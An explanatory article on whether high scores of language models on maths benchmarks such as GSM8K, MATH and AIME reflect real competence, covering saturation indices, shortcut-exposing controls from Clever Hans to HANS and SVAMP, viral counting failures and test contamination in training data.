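# Benchmark saturation in language models: whether high scores on mathematical tasks reflect genuine competence

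## What a benchmark score measures and when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Mathematics suits this purpose because a maths problem usually has one right answer that a program can check. The best models now score near the maximum on most mathematical benchmarks. Models have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

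Language models that score highly on mathematical tasks can still miscount a short list. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and asked how many items there were. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the typical model lost count at about 50 items and the best at 627. A person with a pencil has no such limit. One leading model counted correctly up to 89 items when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. A few months earlier, *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or an odd number of ones.

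These failures are surprising in a model that scores 97% on a maths exam. The score may overstate the model's ability, or miscounting may be a narrow defect that has little to do with mathematics. Deciding between these explanations requires understanding what the score measures, starting with how a model takes an exam.

### How a model takes a maths test

Inspect, a testing program from the UK government's AI Security Institute, builds every test from a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that answers each question, and a "scorer" that evaluates the answers. The solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.

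The model receives the question as a piece of text called a prompt. Software splits the text into tokens, short chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently on two tries.

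Most maths prompts ask the model to show its working. The prompt for Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which the model-testing company ran until scores got too high to be useful, tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The written steps serve as scratch paper, because the model computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a fairly small model trained on school problems solved 20.6% of them when it wrote a solution first and 5.2% when it answered straight away. However, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports that models did slightly worse on competition problems when they wrote out steps before answering. Reasoning models, which developers later trained to write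 a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, do benefit on such problems. Vals AI measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 95.4% on AIME with its reasoning switched on and 76.9% with it off.

Some testers also allow tools. The models that Cobbe and colleagues trained kept making arithmetic errors, so the team taught them to mark each calculation and used a calculator to fill in the result instead of having the model generate it. Other set-ups let the model write and run code. Scores with and without a calculator measure different things, even on the same questions.

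A program then marks the response by comparing the boxed answer with the reference answer in the answer key. It ignores everything else in the response, including the working. The program needs rules for harmless differences in how answers are written. The rules Hendrycks and colleagues wrote accept 0.5 for 1/2, ignore spaces and allow a missing unit.

### GSM8K, MATH and AIME

Three tests come up again and again in arguments about whether models can do mathematics.

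GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021 with the paper by Cobbe and colleagues, contains 8,500 word problems at the level of grade school, written by people the company hired. About 7,500 are for training and the rest, 1,319 in the published version, are for testing. A problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Here is an invented one in the same style:

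> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 50 rolls in the morning and half of the rest in the afternoon. How many rolls does she have left?

A good solution computes 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 50 = 22, then 22 ÷ 2 = 11, but only the final answer, 11, counts toward the score. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, so 98% may be about as high as a perfect solver can score. They did not expect models to score that high soon. Extrapolating from the models of the day, they estimated that ordinary training on their dataset would require a model with 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80%, some 57,000 times the size of the largest model they used.

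MATH is a harder benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues collected its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For a rough human comparison, the team gave 20 problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18, missing two because of arithmetic errors. Testers now mostly use a subset of 500 problems called MATH-500.

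AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, was designed for high-school students who did very well in an earlier round. According to the organiser's page, the MAA's *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*, candidates get three hours for 15 questions and may not use a calculator, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. This makes answers easy to mark and lucky guesses rare. Organisers set two versions a year, which gives model testers 30 new questions. The median student gets four to six out of 15. In April 2026 the model in first place on Vals AI's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 98.13%, and the model in fifth place scored 96.67%. The test had 60 questions, from the 2024 and 2025 exams, so the gap between first and fifth was smaller than one question. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark.

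### From the score to the skill

Leaderboards usually report pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Because each attempt involves chance, Vals AI ran every model eight times on each exam and averaged the results. Averaging evens out the model's own randomness, but the small number of questions still leaves the score uncertain. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a version of the newest exam for the Inspect program, has 30 problems, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, scored 76.7% on it with a standard error of 7.9 points. The standard error is a rough measure of how far a score may be from what the model would get on unlimited similar questions. Here the plausible range is about 61% to 92%.

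People care about a model's competence, meaning its stable ability to solve the whole class of problems from which a test samples, while performance is only what the model did on the test. The standard error can be used to infer competence from performance only if the questions are a fair sample of the class, and they often aren't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by a team of 29 experts, found that 27.0% relied at least partly on questions that were conveniently available and only 17.1% used any random sampling. AIME, for example, forbids calculators, so its setters pick numbers that a student can handle by hand, and a high score does not predict how a model would cope with more awkward numbers.

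Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The concept comes from psychology, where it developed around traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues read, only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. I think validity depends on the claim a score is used to support. When the reviewers applied their own checklist to GSM8K, they found it a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, though they thought leaked questions had probably raised scores over the years. They were less comfortable with treating a GSM8K score as evidence of "logical reasoning".

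 The same 97% can be good evidence that a model does school arithmetic and poor evidence that it reasons well in general.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested such labels statistically. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Some of this may come from the choice of models, whose sizes ran from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters where known. Large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything, which makes all rankings look alike, and Desai and colleagues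 acknowledge that they did not correct for such a general factor. Their result means that the label "reasoning" is weak evidence of what a benchmark measures, though it leaves open whether reasoning and knowledge differ inside a model.

### Three readings of a high score

If a model scores 97% on GSM8K, the simplest explanation is that it can do school arithmetic and that the missing 3% comes from slips and faulty questions. This explanation is probably correct for many models and tests.

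A model may also have used a shortcut, such as memory, that yields the right answer without the skill. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that popular test sets such as AIME 2024 are widely available online, which makes it hard to separate reasoning from memorisation. Vals AI noticed that scores can differ considerably between the 2024 and 2025 exams. Memorisation of the older exam would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty.

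A model may also have a skill but apply it unreliably. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5 scored 69% on the hardest AIME problems in 2025 but solved each of them at least once in four tries. Each question has a thousand possible answers, so luck can't explain this result, and Epoch AI attributed the shortfall to unreliability. The sample was only four problems, but the results were similar on the harder half of another student competition, where GPT-5 averaged 78% and solved all but one of 15 problems at least once. The pass@k metric counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, while the stricter pass^k requires all k to succeed. An unreliable model scores much higher on pass@k than on pass^k.

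A single pass@1 score can't distinguish between competence, memorization and unreliability, and a real model may show all three. It may be competent with fractions, have memorized a few answers, and tend to make mistakes in long sums. On new questions of the same kind, a model that relies on memory should score lower, while a competent one should score about the same. Repeated attempts at the same question reveal unreliability.

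The counting failures don't refute the first reading on their own. Neither GSM8K nor AIME includes problems that require counting ninety identical letters, so a model could be fully competent at the problems those tests sample and still miscount. The failures do show that we can't assume a model that solves AIME problems can do everything easier, although that assumption works well for people.

### When a benchmark is saturated

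Once all the leading models score in the high nineties, a benchmark is of little use for choosing between them. The score at which a benchmark counts as saturated depends on the definition. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, call a benchmark saturated once any model reaches 80%. By that rule, 27 of the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used were saturated. The companies also tended to drop a benchmark once their scores on it were high. The 80% rule is easy to apply but crude, because a test on which the best models score 82%, 88% and 94% still separates them.

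*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation. Models can all score about 30%, for example, because they lack the same ability, and a new kind of model may then spread the scores out again. The conference slides for the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where this happened.

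Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation of a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

To find out which benchmarks saturate, the team studied 60 text-only benchmarks that were between one month and nine and a half years old. They drew these from 61 reports that the big developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then added some widely cited and some less common tests. Twenty-three researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties, including age, size, language, answer format and who wrote the questions. On the team's index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

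Age and the number of test questions had the most consistent effects on saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is modest and the simple trend was not statistically significant, but age predicted saturation when the researchers analyzed all the properties together. Citations no longer predicted saturation once the researchers accounted for age. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Tests written by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age, although the groups differed enough in age to leave some doubt. Multiple-choice tests were no more or less saturated than tests with free answers.

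The finding that drew most attention to itself in the paper's abstract concerns secrecy. 

In the study, keeping test questions private gave no measurable protection against saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that privacy doesn't help. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so four private ones would all escape saturation by chance roughly one time in 14. On a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks, even that result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The purpose of keeping questions private is to stop models from training on them, and a private benchmark can still saturate because models have learned the skill it tests.

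### The saturation index

The index that Akhtar and colleagues use compares the gap between the first and the fifth model with the noise in their scores:

S = exp(−R²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, SE is the standard error of the gap between them, and m is the effective number of questions. If the gap is much smaller than SE, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. An S of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, at least 0.9 as very high, and below 0.01 as very low. On MATH-500, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an S of 0.92.

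In the textbook formula, m would be n, the number of questions in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and they did not want the largest ones to dominate.

If the best model scores 97% and the fifth scores 95% on a test the size of GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, the formula uses the square root of 1,319, about 36.3, as the number of questions. SE is then the square root of 0.0291/36.3 + 0.0475/36.3, or about 0.046, which makes R about 0.44 and S 0.83, a high level of saturation. With the same scores but the full 1,319 questions, SE falls to 0.0076, R rises to 2.62, and S falls to 0.001, which is very low. The results differ because a two-point lead is about 26 questions on the full test but less than one question on a test of 36.

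Whether a large benchmark counts as saturated can therefore depend on the choice of m. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size instead, the ranking of benchmarks by saturation barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them kept the same label. The index is much better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated, so the figure of 29 out of 60 is approximate. Some discount to the test size is defensible, since leaderboards differ in prompts and settings and the true noise is larger than the textbook formula allows, but there is no particular reason to use a square root.

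The choice between the square root and the full number of questions matters less for small tests. For Vals AI's AIME scores, which are based on 60 questions, the formula gives 0.97 with the square root and 0.78 with the full number, so AIME is saturated by either version.

A second difficulty is that the formula includes the number of questions. If two tests have identical scores, the longer one automatically gets the lower S, so the finding that long tests resist saturation is partly arithmetic. The formula also uses the best score so far in place of the test's actual ceiling. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 with its top models at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, but by the index alone LiveBench is more saturated than MATH-500.

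## Earlier cases in which a simple test exposed a shallow skill

To find out whether a high score comes from a skill or a shortcut, researchers usually run a small extra test in which the shortcut doesn't work. The practice is older than computers, and its best-known subject was a horse named Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. His owner believed in the horse's abilities, so people who looked for trickery found none.

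The psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner didn't, and he checked whether it mattered that the horse, Hans, could see the questioner. Hans was reliable only when he could see someone who knew the answer. In 1907 Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements. Questioners tensed while they waited for the right number of taps and relaxed when it came, and Hans then stopped tapping. The sums were no harder in the blinded trials, so difficulty couldn't explain his failures.

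Hans's owner could have asked him a thousand more sums without discovering this, because Hans would have received the same cue each time. Similarly, adding questions to a benchmark shrinks the standard error but doesn't expose a shortcut that works on all of them.

The same precaution can confirm a skill. Almost a century later, the owners of Rico, a border collie, reported that he understood more than 200 words. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology laid out objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another. The owner then asked for an object chosen at random, and Rico went to fetch it from the other room, where nobody could give him a hint. He got 37 out of 40 right.

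### Reading comprehension and inference

By 2017 computers seemed to have nearly mastered reading comprehension. In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a program reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a stretch of the text. The best system scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer.

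Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but answered a different one. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", then inserted a stock answer to produce a sentence about the NBC division of Central Park. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the right answer.

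When Jia and Liang added a sentence to each paragraph, the average F1 of sixteen published question-answering systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This test was harsh because the procedure tried up to five sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the score most. With one approved sentence chosen at random, the systems averaged about 47%, while people went from 92.6% to 89.2%. Across four of the systems, 96.6% of the errors caused by the added sentences were answers taken from those sentences. The systems had evidently learned to find a passage that shares words with the question, which is usually the right passage in an ordinary Wikipedia paragraph.

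Jia and Liang then retrained one system, BiDAF, on paragraphs with such sentences added, and its score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used new stock answers, with Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean, the retrained system scored 39.2% and the original 34.3%. The retrained system seemed to have learned mainly to ignore the last sentence and reject the old stock answers.

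*Power in Numbers* (2024) tried this remedy again with a newer small model, ELECTRA-Small, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write five distracting sentences for every question. It is unclear whether the 2017 sentences would mislead today's large models. A good score on them would prove little, because they have been public for nine years.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produced a more surprising score on a test of argument. Each item gives a claim and a reason, for instance that you should take an umbrella because it is raining. The argument needs an unstated premise, called a warrant, which in this case is that it is bad to get wet. The system has to choose between this warrant and an alternative, such as "it is good to get wet", that would support the opposite claim. The best of BERT's 20 training runs reached 77%, three points below people with no training in the task.

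Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted BERT's score on an argument comprehension task because the task requires a lot of knowledge about the world that BERT hadn't been given. They hid the claim and the reason, leaving only the two warrants to choose between. This left no argument to understand, yet BERT's best run still got 71%. Some words hinted at the correct answer, especially "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items.

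Niven and Kao cancelled such cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which made the other warrant the right one. For example, "it is good to get wet" supports the claim that you shouldn't take an umbrella. Each warrant was now right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording alone could not reveal the answer. BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%, the same as chance.

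Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test supports this for the models they trained, which had only 1,210 training examples, but a different model with more data might do better. Training on negated items raised BERT's accuracy above chance, but Niven and Kao attributed that gain to other word patterns, so this fix was also specific to the test. It is unclear how later models do on the balanced test.

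The third case concerns inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI, a large benchmark for this task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assumed a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. That assumption would help a model on MNLI, because the training data had 2,158 pairs that fit it and only 261 that contradicted it.

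McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from templates and called the set HANS. Half the pairs fit the rule and half break it. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors" but doesn't imply it. BERT and three other models nearly always answered that the second sentence follows, so they were almost perfect on the pairs that fit the rule and mostly below 10% on the pairs that break it. Guessing would have scored around 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model was consistently applying a wrong rule. BERT didn't always follow the rule. It scored 0% on swaps like the example above, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

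The fix for HANS generalised better than the one for SQuAD, though BERT still relied on shortcuts in places. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, about 8% of its size, and most models then did very well on HANS. To check whether BERT had just memorised the templates, they held some sentence types out of training. BERT coped with some of these, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". It scored 0% on passive pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, probably because the passives left in its training data were mostly pairs in which it doesn't. The extra training also improved results on another team's data set with different vocabulary and grammar, with large gains on short sentences and small gains on long ones.

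### Word problems and multiplication

By 2021 many researchers considered the simplest English math word problems, up to fourth-grade level, solved. The best program, Graph2Tree, scored 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A, two collections of such problems. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) deleted the question from each test problem and left only the story. Graph2Tree still scored 77.7% on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A.

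Some of this is reasonable, since a person told that Jack has 8 pens and gives 3 to Mary could guess the question. Patel and colleagues therefore also built a solver that ignores word order, and it scored 77.9% on MAWPS. It often relied on a single word. When a postman delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses, the solver correctly multiplied, based on the word "every". When the problem instead gave a total of 24 letters and asked for the number of houses, it multiplied again and answered 72 instead of 8.

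The team then wrote 1,000 new problems, called SVAMP, by varying 100 old ones. They changed the question, added an irrelevant number, or swapped who gives and who receives. The arithmetic stayed as easy as before, with one or two operations per problem. Graph2Tree scored 43.8% overall, with 78.3% on problems containing two numbers but only 25.4% on those containing three. Much of its earlier success therefore came from problems that didn't require choosing which numbers to use. Deleting the questions lowered its SVAMP score to 30.8%, which suggests that some of the new problems can still be answered without the question, though fewer than before.

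Adding SVAMP problems to the training data raised the best score on unseen ones to about 65%. This was a real improvement, but it left about a third of these fourth-grade problems unsolved, and Patel and colleagues did not test whether it carried over to problems of another design. General language models have since replaced programs like Graph2Tree. They solve most of GSM8K, whose problems are generally longer, so they would probably do well on SVAMP too. However, this is an inference from a different benchmark, and it does not show how many problems current models could answer with the question removed.

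A control can also consist of sorting questions that already exist. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50 and to give the answer directly, without written working. They then computed a performance gap:

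Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A model that has learned how to multiply should have a gap near zero. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the products right and had a gap of 77.6 points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. On addition, it got 88.2% right but still had a gap of 16.8 points.

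This evidence is weaker than that from HANS or the balanced arguments because Razeghi and colleagues only observed a correlation. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text and easy to multiply by, which could explain some of the gap. They make no causal claim and allow that such confounders may exist.

Another limit of the measure, which matters for newer models, is that a gap can appear only where there are errors. GPT-J-6B reached 100% with 16 examples on converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, so the gap had to be zero. A current model that gets every two-digit product right would also show no gap. A tester would need longer numbers to find out whether the dependence on frequency has disappeared or has only moved to harder problems. It is therefore an open question whether later models improved in a general way or were just trained on more numbers.

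### Three failures that went viral in 2024

Until about 2023, research papers revealed most such weaknesses. Users began to find them once millions of people had chatbots. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), describes how someone usually notices a glaring failure on a simple question, and researchers then follow up with larger, systematic tests. The three best-known failures of 2024 got very different amounts of follow-up.

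The most famous case is the question of how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". The largest models of the day kept answering two. The usual explanation is tokenization, which splits text into chunks called tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and splits it differently if it contains capitals or follows a bracket. A handful of ordinary ways to write the word involve 22 different tokens. The model receives these tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn from its training text how each one is spelled.

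Rabe and colleagues tested this explanation by training pairs of small models on the same data in the same order, giving one model in each pair extra information about the letters in each token. At the largest size, somewhat under a billion parameters, the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3. Because one question proves little, they also tried 2,450 letter-counting questions, and the extra information raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4%. Tokenization is therefore part of the cause. But even with the spelling, the modified model got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, so it must have some other difficulty too, presumably with counting.

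Leading models now answer the original question correctly. Rabe and colleagues see signs that developers explicitly trained them on it, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still got slight variants wrong in November 2025. Smaller models remain poor at letter counting in general. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, three families of open-weight models from 2024, scored close to the 33% expected from random answers.

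Reasoning models have an advantage here because they can write out the letters one by one and count them, but the old answer can still reappear. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) prints such a model's working on the misspelling "strawberrry". The model listed the letters and correctly found four R's, but then spelled out the normal word and gave the count for "strawberry" as two.

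In the same year people shared screenshots in which chatbots answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The chatbots may have been following the order used for software versions and numbered document sections, which are common in training text and in which 9.11 does come after 9.9. A screenshot of one question and one answer can't establish this. A proper control would test the same kind of comparison in a different context and with new numbers, for example by asking whether a plank of 7.12 metres is longer than one of 7.8 metres. Without such a control, a correct answer from a newer model could mean either that it handles decimals better or that this particular pair was in its training data.

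The third failure has received the most careful study. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models a one-line problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o got it right 64.9% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43.1%. Most models scored below 20%, and some never answered correctly. NuminaMath-7B, which had just won a competition by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, scored close to zero.

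These averages are a little unfair to the models because they include prompts that forbade them to write any working. The swings in accuracy between versions of the problem are harder to explain this way. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother, even when the prompt told it to think carefully. The most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the problem.

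To rule out simpler explanations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the story and changed the question. Most models scored near 100% when asked how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. So the models could add and count Alice as a girl. They made errors when they had to work out the family relations from her brother's perspective. The study isolates that step well, but unlike the work on HANS, it doesn't identify a cue that explains why models succeeded with one set of numbers and failed with another.

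Later results show how hard it is to tell whether a model has overcome such a weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem was published, and it solved three of the four published versions every time. Nezhurina and colleagues then gave it an unpublished variant in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother and the problem states how many sisters she has and how many brothers he has. Its accuracy fell sharply and again varied widely with the numbers. They suspected that its training data had included the original problem. To test whether that could produce such a pattern, they trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near perfect on most versions of the original but remained poor on the variant. This shows that training on the original problem can produce the pattern, but it doesn't prove that this happened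 with Claude.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, made a more convincing, though incomplete, advance. It was right nearly every time on the original problem, on the close variant and on a harder problem about cousins that most other models failed. The smaller o1-mini scored close to zero on the cousin problem. On a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 80% depending on a single number in the text. It is unclear how models released since early 2025 do on these problems.

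### Removing the cue and keeping the task

Most of these controls, like Pfungst's, disable one cue, leave the task unchanged and test whether accuracy survives. If it collapses, it depended on the cue. Niven and Kao, and Patel and colleagues, also ran the reverse experiment, in which they kept the cue and removed the task. A high score on word problems without questions shows that a system could do well on the benchmark by a shortcut. It doesn't show that any particular system takes the shortcut, as Patel and colleagues say of their own word-order experiment. The case against BERT is strong because both kinds of experiment support it.

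The method works only if the altered test is no harder for someone who has the skill, and checking that requires a comparison with people. HANS was harder than MNLI for crowd workers, who scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97% on the HANS sample. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), whereas the models were nearly perfect on one half and nearly always wrong on the other. Extra difficulty might explain the models' lower scores, but not the large gap between the halves.

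How the testers chose their questions also affects what their results show. Jia and Liang's main test kept the sentence that hurt each system most, and the strawberry question became famous because models got it wrong. Questions chosen this way can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it matters. Patel and colleagues wrote their variations without looking at any model's mistakes, so 43.8% is a fairer estimate of how Graph2Tree would do on simple problems in general. Later tests have used the same approach, including GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into GSM8K problems, and Dai and Fan's strings of identical items.

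### How long an exposed failure lasts

Each of these results describes particular systems at a particular date, though people often cite them as facts about language models in general. Critics who rely on the strawberry screenshots are describing models that few people still use. GPT-4o was the best model on the sibling problem in mid-2024, and o1-preview had nearly solved it by the end of the year. On the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single attempt at its highest reasoning effort.

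Song and colleagues classify some failures as fundamental, meaning they are usually built into the architecture of language models and appear across many tasks. The history of these tests is a reason to use that label cautiously. Tokenization is a clear example of an architectural cause of spelling errors, yet models that still use tokens have become better at spelling. Their survey describes a similar change in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-4 struggled with tasks that are trivial for children. Newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard ones, although small changes to the wording can still cause errors.

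Progress on a published test is also ambiguous because developers can train on the test. The retrained BiDAF and the retrained Llama each had excellent scores on the test that had revealed their weakness, and only a close variant showed how little had changed. Anyone who publishes such a test would do well to keep a close variant private and run it on later models, as Nezhurina and colleagues could with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they happened to have one ready. For the old SQuAD, argument and word-problem tests, a high score today could reflect either a general skill or nine years of exposure to the tests.

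The method still finds large failures in newer models. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared riddles that depend on a trick with altered versions whose plain answer is correct. In one well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon can simply be the father, and a model that looks for a trick will get it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on the real riddles and 30.1% on the altered ones. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 84.4% to 38.0%, and it still looked for a trick in 63.7% of the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%. A user could not have predicted the gap between Claude and Gemini on the altered riddles from their scores on the real ones, which were a point apart.

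## Test questions that were in the training data

Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained on their sibling problem, but they couldn't check. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is hard to prove because few developers publish that data. The evidence comes from the few models whose training data is public and from indirect tests of the others.

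### How test questions get in and why filters miss them

Much training text comes from the web, where GSM8K, MATH and old AIME exams have been available for years. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that some pages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. Test questions also get in by mistake. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One part contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

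Developers usually try to filter out such copies. A standard filter looks for runs of words that a training text shares with a test question; OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 words in a row. Such filters catch exact copies but little else. The baker problem in the first section has 31 words. If someone replaces "rolls" with "buns" and "afternoon" with "evening", no run of 13 words survives, although the arithmetic and the answer stay the same. A translation shares even fewer words with the original.

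When NVIDIA checked the candidate training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models, it found matches for a quarter of the MATH-500 problems, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Some matches were Chinese translations, and a few of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Before training, NVIDIA removed the matches it had found.

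The company measured how much each filter misses by altering the questions of two benchmarks outside mathematics in 13 ways, including typing errors, cropping, paraphrase and translation. On the benchmark of software tasks, word matching alone caught 26.3% of the altered questions, and a language model that judged pairs of texts caught 87.5%. In practice the model is given only pairs already picked out by methods that use less computation, so it can't find a copy that all of those methods missed.

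Even 26.3% may overstate how well word matching works, because NVIDIA's altered set included exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for texts that posed the same task as a programming test question in different words. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these pairs of text and question.

A looser filter makes the opposite mistake of removing problems that only resemble test questions, because maths problems on the same topic look alike. Software can convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then discard any text whose similarity to a test question exceeds a chosen threshold. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) checked 16 open collections of maths training problems, about 1.67 million items, against GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and another competition. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled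 removals were different problems from the test questions they matched. The share of correct removals stayed below the paper's 90% target at every threshold tested, up to 0.98.

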